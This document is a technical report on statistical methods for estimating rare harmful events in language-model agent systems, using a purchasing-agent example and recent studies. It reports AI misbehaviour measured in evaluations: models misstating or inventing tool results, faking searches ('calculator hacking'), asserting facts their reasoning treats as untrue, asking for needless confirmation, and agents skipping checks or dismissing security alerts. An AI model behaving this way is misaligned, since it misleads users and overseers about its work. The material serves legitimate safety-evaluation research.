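Suppose the altered model changes each payment decision slightly, so that each decision's weight is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average squared weight of one decision is then 1.01. With 500 payments a week, the average squared weight of a run is 1.01^500, or about 145, so 10,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 70. If each of the 40 agents makes 100 such decisions, the average squared weight is about 2 × 10^17, and no feasible number of runs would help. The weights vary even more when agents reason at length before acting, because every token of altered reasoning multiplies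 the run's weight by another factor.

Blending the altered model with the original at each token offers little protection against large weights. With equal parts of both, one token's weight can't exceed 2, but the combined weight of ten tokens can reach 1,024. It is better to toss a fair coin at the start of each run to choose either the original or the altered agents for the whole run. The run's weight is then its probability under the original agents divided by the average of its probabilities under the two sets of agents. This weight can't exceed 2, although many altered runs may have weights near zero.

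Testers can also alter fewer decisions. Each decision that the original model makes contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight, as does each response from the simulated suppliers or bank. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations, in which only the altered model's turns affect the weight, though they tested only single replies. The purchasing company could alter only the agent that approves new suppliers, and only when it is deciding whether to approve one. But this would miss failures that need several agents to go wrong at once.

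Many testers could not use these methods. Steering and retraining require access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), which companies that sell a model as an online service usually keep private. Testers could instead use a prompt that encourages misbehaviour, but they would still need the probability of every output token under both the test prompt and the real one. Many services return no token probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens. For now, usually only the developer can do action-level sampling on a leading model.

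Scenario-level sampling requires no access to the model, so the purchasing company can do it with any agent it can run. The company knows from its records how often outages and supplier changes occur. It can use about half of its runs to simulate ordinary weeks, in case the event has causes nobody thought of.

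## Splitting runs at intermediate stages

In splitting, testers run the simulation until some runs have moved closer to the event, then copy those runs and continue each copy separately. Unlike importance sampling, which makes the event more common by changing the scenarios or the agents, splitting leaves both unchanged. Testers don't need token probabilities, so splitting works with any model, as long as they can save and restart the simulation around it.

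### Three stages of a bad payment

The purchasing company could use splitting for its routine weeks. Its 400 routine runs produced no event, and its managers need to know whether the event rate in those weeks is below about 0.028%. Suppose that a bad payment in a routine week has to pass through three stages:

1. An unverified supplier enters the ledger, for example because an agent creates a duplicate record for a known supplier. This happens in 5% of routine weeks.
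2. A second agent approves the new record. This happens in 4% of the weeks that reach stage 1.
3. A payment above $10,000 to that supplier executes. This happens in 10% of the weeks that reach stage 2.

The probability of the event is the product of the three:

0.05 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a week

The 4% and the 10% each apply only to weeks that reached the previous stage, so the product doesn't require the stages to be independent. It does require that no payment can skip a stage.

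The sample-size formula for direct sampling gives about 500,000 routine weeks for estimating this probability with a relative error of 10%. With splitting, the testers simulate 2,000 routine weeks and save the simulation's complete state whenever an unverified supplier enters the ledger, which should happen in about 100 of them. They then start 2,000 partial runs from those saved states, 20 from each. About 80 of these will reach an approval. The testers save those states too and start another 2,000 partial runs, 25 from each, of which about 200 will end in a payment. The estimate is (100/2,000) × (80/2,000) × (200/2,000), or 0.0002.

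If all the restarts were independent, the squared relative errors of the three stages would add up:

0.95/100 + 0.96/80 + 0.9/200 = 0.026

The square root is about 16%. Direct sampling would need about 190,000 full weeks to match that, which would cost $3.8 million at $20 a week. The 6,000 runs in the three stages would cost at most $120,000.

### Runs that share an ancestor

The 16% is too optimistic because the restarts are not independent. The 2,000 second-stage runs all come from 100 saved weeks, and the 20 runs from each week share the same history up to the point where it was saved.

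Suppose that a tenth of the duplicate records look convincing, and that the second agent approves these 40% of the time and never approves the others. The average approval rate is still 4%, but the 100 saved weeks may contain 7 or 13 convincing duplicates instead of the expected 10, and restarting the weeks more often doesn't change that number. The relative error of the second stage rises from 11% to 31%, and that of the whole estimate from 16% to at least 33%. The error of the whole estimate may be higher still, because the 80 approvals come from only about ten of the original weeks, and whatever those weeks have in common carries over into the third stage.

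This could change the managers' decision. The upper end of a 95% interval around 0.02% is about 0.033% with an error of 33%, but about 0.026% with an error of 16%, which is just below their limit of 0.028%.

To measure the true error, the testers should repeat the whole procedure several times, each time from fresh initial weeks, and see how much the estimates differ. If no run in a repetition reaches the next stage, that repetition's estimate is zero and has to stay in the average, because discarding it would bias the result upwards. If the estimates differ a lot, the testers should add more first-stage weeks, since extra copies of the same ancestors will help little.

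### Giving every run a weight

Counting stage by stage becomes awkward when a run can move away from the event again, for example because someone removes the duplicate supplier on Wednesday. The weighted ensemble method, which researchers developed in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind, gives every run a weight instead. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models, with partly written texts as the runs. It works as follows:

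1. Start N runs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend every run to the next checkpoint with the unaltered model. The weights stay the same.
3. Group the runs so that those in a group seem about equally likely to end in the event.
4. Give each group the same number of places, and fill them by drawing at random from the runs in that group, with heavier runs more likely to be drawn. Runs in small groups get copied, and some runs in crowded groups get dropped.
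5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint, let the runs finish, and add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

For example, suppose that 4 of 100 runs look promising at a checkpoint, so their combined weight is 0.04. If each group continues as 50 copies, each promising copy has a weight of 0.04 / 50 = 0.0008, and each of the others has a weight of 0.96 / 50 = 0.0192. If 5 promising copies and none of the others end in the event, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004.

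Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the runs are grouped. Grouping affects only the precision. When N is large, each group at each checkpoint adds roughly this much to the variance of the estimate:

(1/N) × (π²/α) × (U + V)

Here π is the group's probability under the unaltered model and α is its share of the runs. V is the variance within the group of the runs' chances of ending in the event, and U measures how unpredictably those chances will change before the next checkpoint. A good grouping keeps V small by putting runs with similar chances together.

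Liu and colleagues tested several groupings on their toxic-story task, with 14,336 samples for each estimate. The table shows three of the groupings.

| How the partial stories were grouped | Share of final texts that were toxic | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0.18 times |
| By toxicity so far | 97% | 0.38 times |
| By the model's internal activity, later by toxicity | 77% | 2.2 times |

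Grouping by toxicity made almost every final text toxic, but the estimate was less precise than one from direct sampling would have been. Early in a story, the toxicity score predicts the ending poorly, and most of the final texts probably descended from a few openings. A high share of runs that reach the event therefore doesn't show that the estimate is precise.

Even the best grouping was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates varied by more than their average of 0.000013. The reference value is also uncertain because it comes from about a million direct samples, which would contain only about 13 toxic stories at that probability.

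The method also did better than activation steering on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26% in three categories. But the model gave harmful answers between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time, often enough that direct sampling with the same budget would have done about as well.

The weighted-ensemble method's clearest advantage appeared when the definition of the event changed. Lowering the toxicity threshold had spoiled the steering estimate, but the stored weighted-ensemble runs still gave a probability within about 1% of the reference value. They remained usable because they came from the unaltered model. If the purchasing company later decides to count split payments, it can rescore its old runs in the same way.

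### Letting a score set the stages

The purchasing company could name its stages in advance, but subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for more than two decades, finds them with a score that measures closeness to failure. A program might draw 1,000 random inputs, run them and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those 100 becomes the first threshold. The program then makes small random changes to the surviving inputs, accepting a change only if the new score is still above the threshold, until it has 1,000 inputs again. The rules for proposing changes also keep the inputs above the threshold in their original proportions. The program repeats this with successively higher thresholds, and each completed level multiplies the probability estimate by 0.1. Parulekar and Liu describe essentially the same procedure under the name adaptive multilevel splitting.

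Every run starts from the beginning, so the testers don't have to save anything partway through a run. The purchasing company could use the method to vary the facts of its scenarios, such as order sizes and delivery dates.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called RareTrap that needs only a model's responses. One of the events it studies is a response of at least 20,000 tokens to a prompt of random words and word fragments. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, RareTrap set thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At the last level, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.0003. This took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one response that long.

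In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, and they note that tied scores can bias the result. If the purchasing company scored each payment by the number of controls it had passed, ties would be common. In that case, the company should multiply by the share of runs that passed each control, not by a fixed 0.1.

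The estimates depended heavily on how the random prompts were made. Eshra and colleagues generated them from the vocabulary of either the model under test or another language model. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.9% with that of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as a measure of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

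Writing a score by hand requires knowing how to recognise when a case is close to failure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*SCARCE*, 2026) instead learn the score from a model's internal activity, using labelled examples of failures and normal cases. On altered images of handwritten digits, their estimates averaged almost exactly the true failure rate of about 0.4%. Subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.96%, because its badly set threshold counted too many near misses as failures.

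Wang and colleagues then estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B would give an unsafe answer if a stated share of its users were hostile. For hostile shares from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction. Unsafe answers were also rare only because the assumed share of hostile users was small. Hostile users got an unsafe answer 5% to 25% of the time, often enough to measure by direct sampling, and the researchers multiplied that rate by the hostile share. If the rate is 15% and one user in 1,000 is hostile, the product is 0.00015. The result therefore provides little evidence about failures that are rare in every situation.

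The learned score did not match the event exactly, so Wang and colleagues applied a correction:

event probability = probability of a high score × (precision / recall)

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real events, and recall is the share of real events that score high. Reusing the correction for a different kind of hostile user gave an error of about 42%. Recalculating it from new labelled cases reduced the error to 2.9%. The purchasing company has only 8 known events, and none in routine weeks, so it could not estimate the recall of such a score with any confidence.

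### Rewriting one run many times

Another approach repeatedly changes a single run. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) started with a complete text, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepted or rejected the new text, favoring texts that scored closer to the rare event. This produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before. The researchers ran such chains with weaker and stronger preferences, then weighted the texts to recover their probabilities under the original model.

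They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write text that is very hard to read. With the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million, the chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. But in the extreme tail, some estimates changed by almost 100% when the chains ran twice as long. Dorman and colleagues conclude that those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but may still change substantially.

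Many of the texts with extreme scores were strings of repeated syllables, because the readability formula counts letters per word. Testers should read some of the runs from any of these methods, in case the logged event isn't the harm they had in mind.

Small changes to one text may never lead to an event that looks quite different. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events whose probabilities they could verify, and it found none of the events rarer than about one in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, so they may have been less inclined to tune it. But Dorman and colleagues also say that an event with no visible intermediate steps needs a substitute score that rises smoothly as a run approaches the event.

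### Splitting an epidemic

Epidemic models resemble simulations of many agents in that the event is a property of a whole population and builds up over time. Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues (2013), in *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis*, applied splitting to a model of HIV in Cuba, where the event was the total number of diagnosed people exceeding a high threshold. Whenever a run reached an intermediate number of diagnoses, the program could copy the population at that moment, including when each person had been diagnosed, and simulate new infections and diagnoses from there. These copies replaced the runs that had not reached that number.

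For comparison, Clémençon and colleagues made a million direct runs and divided them into 1,000 batches of 1,000. Each splitting estimate also used 1,000 runs at a time.

| Threshold (diagnosed people) | Estimate from all direct runs | Direct batches with no event | Average splitting estimate | Standard error of one splitting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 0.0034 | 2.4% | 0.0035 | 0.0017 |
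| 8,800 | 0.00017 | 84.4% | 0.00015 | 0.0003 |
| 9,000 | 0.000014 | 98.6% | 0.000004 | 0.00004 |

Splitting did poorly at the highest threshold, where a batch of 1,000 direct runs is also clearly useless. The average estimate from splitting was less than a third of the direct estimate, and its standard error was ten times that average. One likely reason is that the program kept only the best 1% of runs at each step, so ten runs were the ancestors of all the others.

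Keeping too few runs can also bias the result. In a simpler epidemic model, direct sampling put the probability of a large outbreak at 0.0144. Most versions of splitting gave about 0.001 when the program kept the best half of the runs at every time step, and about 0.014 when it kept 95%. The estimate is a product of the fractions kept, so after nine halvings it could be no higher than 0.5^9, or about 0.002. The program had already dropped some outbreaks that started slowly but would have become large.

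Clémençon and colleagues recommend choosing the levels, during the simulation if necessary, so that the probabilities of passing them are about equal. The purchasing company's probabilities of 5%, 4% and 10% are reasonably close. If one stage had a probability of 0.0001, splitting at the other stages would help little, and the testers would have to find an intermediate step within that stage.

### What an agent simulation has to provide

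A simulation of 40 purchasing agents has a much larger state than an epidemic model, whose state is a short list of numbers and dates. To restart a simulated week from Wednesday afternoon, the testers need every agent's conversation history and memory, the ledger and supplier register, unopened emails, scheduled tasks and the simulated clock. If language models play the suppliers, the testers also need those models' histories. Each copy of the simulation needs its own ledger, or a payment in one copy will appear in another.

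The testers can check that saving and reloading doesn't affect the results by running 500 weeks without interruption and another 500 that they save and reload on Wednesday but don't copy. Both groups should have about the same shares of new suppliers, approvals and payments.

The copies must also make fresh random choices after the restart. If the saved state includes the position of the random number generator, all 20 copies of a week will be identical, and 2,000 restarts will contain no more information than 100. The same can happen if the agents always choose their most probable next word and nothing around them varies.

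The hardest requirement to meet is a score that tracks progress towards the event. Yang and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent deleted important data, gives no sign of progress before it happens. The ideal score would be the probability that the event will occur, given the run so far. At the start of a run, this is the probability the testers want to estimate, so calculating the score is as hard as the original problem. Training a model to predict the score requires examples of the event, and at a probability of 0.0002, only one in every 5,000 ordinary runs provides one on average.

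For weighted ensemble, the score only has to separate runs that are more likely to reach the event from those that are less likely. A fault tree is a sensible starting point for building the score, since it already lists the steps that lead to the event. But some failures have no intermediate steps. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays it within the same minute, there is no intermediate stage at which to copy the run, and the testers would do better to change the mix of scenarios.

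### Failures that skip the stages

Suppose the purchasing system also has an emergency payment route that needs no approval and leads to a bad payment in one routine week in 10,000. The true event rate is then 0.0003, but multiplying the three stage probabilities still gives 0.0002. Repeating the whole procedure would not reveal that the estimate is a third too low.

The testers can include such payments if they let all 2,000 first-stage weeks run until Friday and count every event, whatever its route. They would then have an 18% chance of seeing at least one emergency payment. Each one would add more than the true rate to the estimate (1/2,000, or 0.0005). As in importance sampling with a rarely simulated route, the estimate would usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

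If they see none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% a week for payments that skip the stages. That is more than seven times the estimate for the known route and far above the managers' limit, so splitting alone cannot show that routine weeks are safe enough. The company can prevent these payments by having its payment software refuse any payment without a recorded approval. It would then need to check that the software does this in the real system as well as in the simulator. It makes sense to place the stages at controls like this, because a run cannot get around them.

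Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed estimating an agent's success rate on a hard task by dividing the task into milestones, measuring how often the agent reaches each one, and multiplying those rates. If the agent fails at a milestone, testers give it the solution and let it continue. Højmark and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that this method underestimated the true success rate on many tasks. The method assumes that the agent must pass the milestones in order, although the agent may find another way. It also assumes that a solution from the testers is as good a starting point as one the agent reached itself.

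When the outcome being estimated is harmful, underestimating its probability is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the purchasing company's testers, to save work, typed an obviously fake supplier into the ledger and started every second-stage run from there. The second agent might approve it only 1% of the time, compared with 4% for the duplicates that agents create by accident, which look more convincing. Multiplying the stage probabilities would then give 0.00005, a quarter of the true rate. The testers should therefore restart only from states that the agents reached on their own, in the proportions in which they reached them.

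## Extrapolating to rarer events, more agents and longer periods

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the event rate in the simulated system. The deployed system may encounter situations too rare to appear in any test, run 400 agents instead of 40, or operate for years without being reset. An analyst has to extrapolate from patterns in the simulation runs to estimate the event rate in such a deployment.

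### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test a chatbot on a thousand queries before release and receive a billion afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts the worst of the later queries from the earlier ones. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the harmful behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.001 will usually look safe in a test, but its probability still shows how close the model came to failing.

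The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score should fall in a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

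s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The testers fit a and b to the ten highest scores, insert the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the result back with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

On this line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−3. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and does so again with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 would have a probability of about 2%.

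Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking Claude models how to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

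A risk model usually needs a different quantity, the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets one response. This chance is 1 − Π(1 − p), where p is a query's chance of producing a harmful response and the product is taken over all queries. It can be high even if every query has a low chance of producing one. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of this quantity were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. An error of that size is still large when the forecast is used to make a decision.

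Most of these tests used the probability of one specific output, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. The probability of an outcome over a simulated week can't be calculated this way. The purchasing company ran each scenario 20 times, so most of its scenarios have an estimated probability of zero, for which the score is undefined. If the company can obtain the token probabilities, it could instead apply the method to a single decision, such as whether an agent approves an unverified supplier, but the forecast would then cover only that decision.

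### When the highest scores in the test mislead

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test, and that the test contains the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

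Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the few highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A bend in the line can make it too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains, the forecast tends to be too low, possibly by a very large amount.

A kind of input missing from the test is the most worrying cause because nobody can detect it from the fit. Suppose a developer sells the purchasing system to 200 companies, which together use it for 10,000 weeks a year, and the register is down all day in 0.1% of those weeks. A random test of 500 weeks has a 61% chance of including no outage, while a year of deployment will include about ten. If behaviour in ordinary weeks has little to do with behaviour in outages, a curve fitted to ordinary weeks cannot predict what happens in an outage. The developer should simulate outages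 deliberately and make a separate forecast for each class of week.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that training against a score can make that score a worse measure of safety. Developers who retrain a model this way should check it with measurements not used in the training.

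Angell and colleagues got a more favourable result. They used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the second group was only about twice as large as the first. Jones and colleagues extrapolated up to a thousand times beyond their test sets. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further than that, and nobody has checked it over that distance.

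### Agents that create further agents

Adding agents can abruptly change the probability of harm if agents can create other agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) models a system in which an agent authorized to take irreversible actions can pass that authority to new agents.

Let p be the chance that one authorised agent causes the harm itself, and R the average number of further agents it authorises. Let H be the chance of harm anywhere in the chain that starts with one agent. The chain is harmless only if the first agent causes no harm and neither does any chain started by the agents it authorises. If their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then

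1 − H = (1 − p) × e^(−R × H)

To see why a threshold appears, replace the exponential with its approximation for small H, which is 1 − RH + (RH)²/2. Rearranging and dropping a very small term gives

(1 − R) × H ≈ p − (RH)²/2

When R is well below 1, the squared term hardly matters and H is about p/(1 − R). The factor 1/(1 − R) is the average number of agents in a chain, 1 + R + R² + …. At R = 1 the left side is zero, so H is about √(2p). Making each agent 100 times safer then makes the whole chain only 10 times safer.

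When R is above 1, some chains never end. A chain that never ends will eventually contain a harmful agent, however small p is, so H cannot fall below the chance that a chain never ends. For R = 1.4, that chance is 51.10%.

The table gives the solutions of the full equation, and the forecasts from a straight line fitted to the first three rows.

| Further agents authorised by each agent (R) | Total harm if p = 0.005 | Straight-line forecast | Total harm if p = 0.00001 |
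|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62% | 0.59% | 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 0.83% | 0.89% | 0.002% |
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 1.20% | 0.003% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 2.4% | 51.10% |

The line fits the first three points well, but at R = 1.4 its forecast is less than a twentieth of the true value. Fitting a line to 1/H instead would have revealed the problem. Below the threshold, H is about p/(1 − R), so 1/H falls in a nearly straight line as R rises. A line through the same three values of 1/H reaches zero at R = 1.01, which is a sign that extrapolation past that point is unreliable.

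These figures are calculations, as Wang says, not measurements of deployed agents. The model assumes that agents fail independently and that chains can grow without limit. If delegation had to stop after five further generations, the same equation would give a total harm of 7.5% at R = 1.4 and p = 0.005. Reducing p to 0.00001 would then lower the total to about 0.016%, so making agents safer is worthwhile again when delegation has a hard limit. Short tests can also mislead, because testers who stopped each run after two further generations would find a total harm of only 2.1% at p = 0.005.

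Testers can estimate R without seeing any harmful events, by counting how many agents each authorised agent authorises. They should leave out agents created near the end of a run, which had little time to delegate. Helpers that can only read and draft do not count. Each agent could create three helpers and R would still be below 1, as long as on average fewer than one in three received authority to act.

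### Predicting the largest populations from the smaller ones

A result from a small group of agents may not carry over to a larger one. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimated a reproduction number for unsupported claims that spread from agent to agent. Without a defence, it rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve. Over the same range, the hallucination rate rose from 9.4% to 15.7%.

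The direction of an effect can change too. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored points for matching. With one model and one pair of words, a single agent preferred the first word, but the bias reversed in groups of six or more. In some other cases, the results kept changing up to about 10,000 agents. (The researchers simulated the largest groups with choice probabilities taken from the models, without running the models themselves.)

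Holding out the largest simulated populations and predicting their results from the smaller ones is a useful check. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for this check. It simulated financial markets of 100 to 2,000 agents, in which harmful agents promoted an asset dishonestly and then sold it. A run counted as a collapse if the promotion spread widely and badly disrupted the market. The share of harmful agents at which half of the runs collapsed fell from 4.7% with 100 agents to 2.2% with 2,000, while their number rose from about 5 to 44, so neither a fixed share nor a fixed number would have described the threshold.

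A power law fitted to the five smaller market sizes predicts a threshold of 2.6% for 2,000 agents, or about 53 harmful agents instead of 44. The error is modest, but it makes the market look safer than it is. When Zhang and colleagues left out each of the six sizes in turn, the power law's average error was only about 10%, half the error for the largest size. Most of those tests interpolated between known sizes, which is easier than extrapolating beyond them. Almost all the agents followed fixed rules, with at most ten in each market running on a language model, so populations made up entirely of language models may scale differently.

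Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, ran a stricter test with language models throughout. Their agents reviewed security alerts, chose whether to escalate or dismiss them, and were rewarded for agreeing with a partner. The researchers first measured how an agent's chance of dismissing an alert depended on its partners' recent choices, using runs of 12 agents without attackers. Before the test runs, they recorded forecasts of how often honest agents would dismiss the alert in populations of 12, 24 and 48, with and without attackers who always dismissed it.

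Every forecast was within five percentage points of the result, but a constant guess of 65% would also have met that standard in the three conditions of an earlier test. 8 of 12 results fell below the narrower ranges that the researchers had calculated. A hold-out test should therefore include a naive forecast and check the stated uncertainty as well as the central estimate. If underestimates would do more harm than overestimates, testers can use the scoring rule that Parulekar and Liu propose, which can penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when a forecast is zero.

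Suppose the purchasing company wants to expand to 400 agents. It could simulate 10, 20 and 40 agents, use the results to predict the outcome at 80, and then simulate 80 to check the prediction. It should also try several curves that fit the smaller systems about equally well and compare their predictions at 400. If one curve gives 2% a week and another gives 20%, the company should report that range as its forecast.

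Passing the test at 80 agents would be weak evidence about 400, since reaching 80 is only a doubling and reaching 400 is a further fivefold increase. In Wang's model, a line through the results for R = 0.2 and 0.4 predicts a total harm of 1.04% at R = 0.6, but the true value is 1.23%. Detecting that error reliably would take more than 10,000 runs, and the threshold would still be above R = 0.6. The company would do better to expand in steps, for example to 80 and then 160 agents, and repeat the test at each step.

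### Weeks that don't start fresh

The purchasing company's simulated weeks all start fresh, so it has in effect tested the first week of deployment 1,000 times. Real agents may carry memories from one week to the next, which may change the weekly rate. If the rate starts at 0.075% and grows by 5% a week, the chance of at least one event in 50 weeks is about 15%, compared with just under 4% at a constant rate. A short test would miss this growth. In 100 simulated ten-week histories, the company could expect 0.9 events with the growth and 0.75 without it.

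An agent's memories can change its behaviour even when nobody is attacking it. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or a liking for low costs, then set them tasks where those preferences did not apply. The agents chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to bring out this effect, so the figures are weak evidence of how common it is in practice. But a purchasing agent that remembers that its manager is impatient could plausibly start to skip checks.

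The length of a run can affect how often attackers succeed, even when agents have a short memory. Magistrali and Shani ran simulations with six attackers among 12 agents and counted the attackers as successful if at least three-quarters of the honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. The attackers never succeeded in a set of four 20-round runs, but they sometimes did in another set of 60-round runs.

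An event rate can rise over time for reasons other than memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an email task in which violations rose over time both for agents with memory and for agents without it, because the emails had changed. The purchasing company therefore needs a comparison group. It could simulate 20 histories of 50 weeks, which would cost $20,000 at $20 a week, and save the agents' memories at the end of each history. It would then run the same outage weeks with the saved memories and with empty ones. If memory doubled the event rate in those weeks from 3% to 6%, about 750 independent runs in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Runs that share a history are not independent, so the company would need rather more.

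The company can also hold out the later weeks of its long histories and predict them from the earlier ones. Since bad payments are rare, it should predict more common events, such as duplicate suppliers or blocked payments. If the rate rises with memory, clearing the agents' memories every Monday would make deployment more like the test, but the agents would lose anything useful they had learned.

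Some changes over time come from outside the agents. Fraudsters learn which invoices get through, staff may check less carefully after a quiet year, and the developer may replace the model with a new version. A longer simulation with the same suppliers, staff and model doesn't include these changes, so the company should give its estimate an expiry date, and rerun the tests sooner if the model or the payment controls change.

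## How simulated rates compare with rates after deployment

To find out how accurate a simulated rate is, someone has to record it and then count the same event in real use. OpenAI has done this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, from invented tool results to help with violent crime. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the real rate, and one was 21 times too low. Forecasts for rarer events and for populations of interacting agents are much harder to check.

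### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The researchers take their scenarios from a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, so they don't have to invent any. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply, which a grader checks for each kind of misbehaviour. As in any replay of recorded use, the scenarios need no separate weights, so the share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast rate for that kind.

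After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real replies. If a grader makes the same mistakes both times, it distorts both rates in the same way, so the comparison can be fair even if neither rate is exactly right.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

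The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The main analysis uses the second set.

Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted. The researchers say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. That may be true of chat, but it is weak evidence about agents whose early actions change what happens later.

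### Forecasting levels and forecasting changes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates for 20 behaviours in each of three releases, or 60 forecasts in total. The median error was a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or about 7 cases when the real number is 10. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the median error is more informative because the correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were exactly ten times too low.

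The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
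| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the replay predicted almost exactly the threefold increase that occurred. The last forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. If the forecast came from the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three events. The exact confidence interval for three events goes up to only 4.4 per 100,000, so a shortage of runs cannot explain the error.

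Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, which is more dangerous in a risk assessment than being too high.

A developer that already has a model in use can also forecast without simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The replay did better than this rule on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. The averages came from a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count. Without counting untrue facts, the behaviour in the table's fourth row, the replay would have done better on average.

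The comparison was also sensitive to a single error in that row. The researchers had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for that behaviour as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting it turned the replay's small lead into a small deficit, and neither difference was statistically significant.

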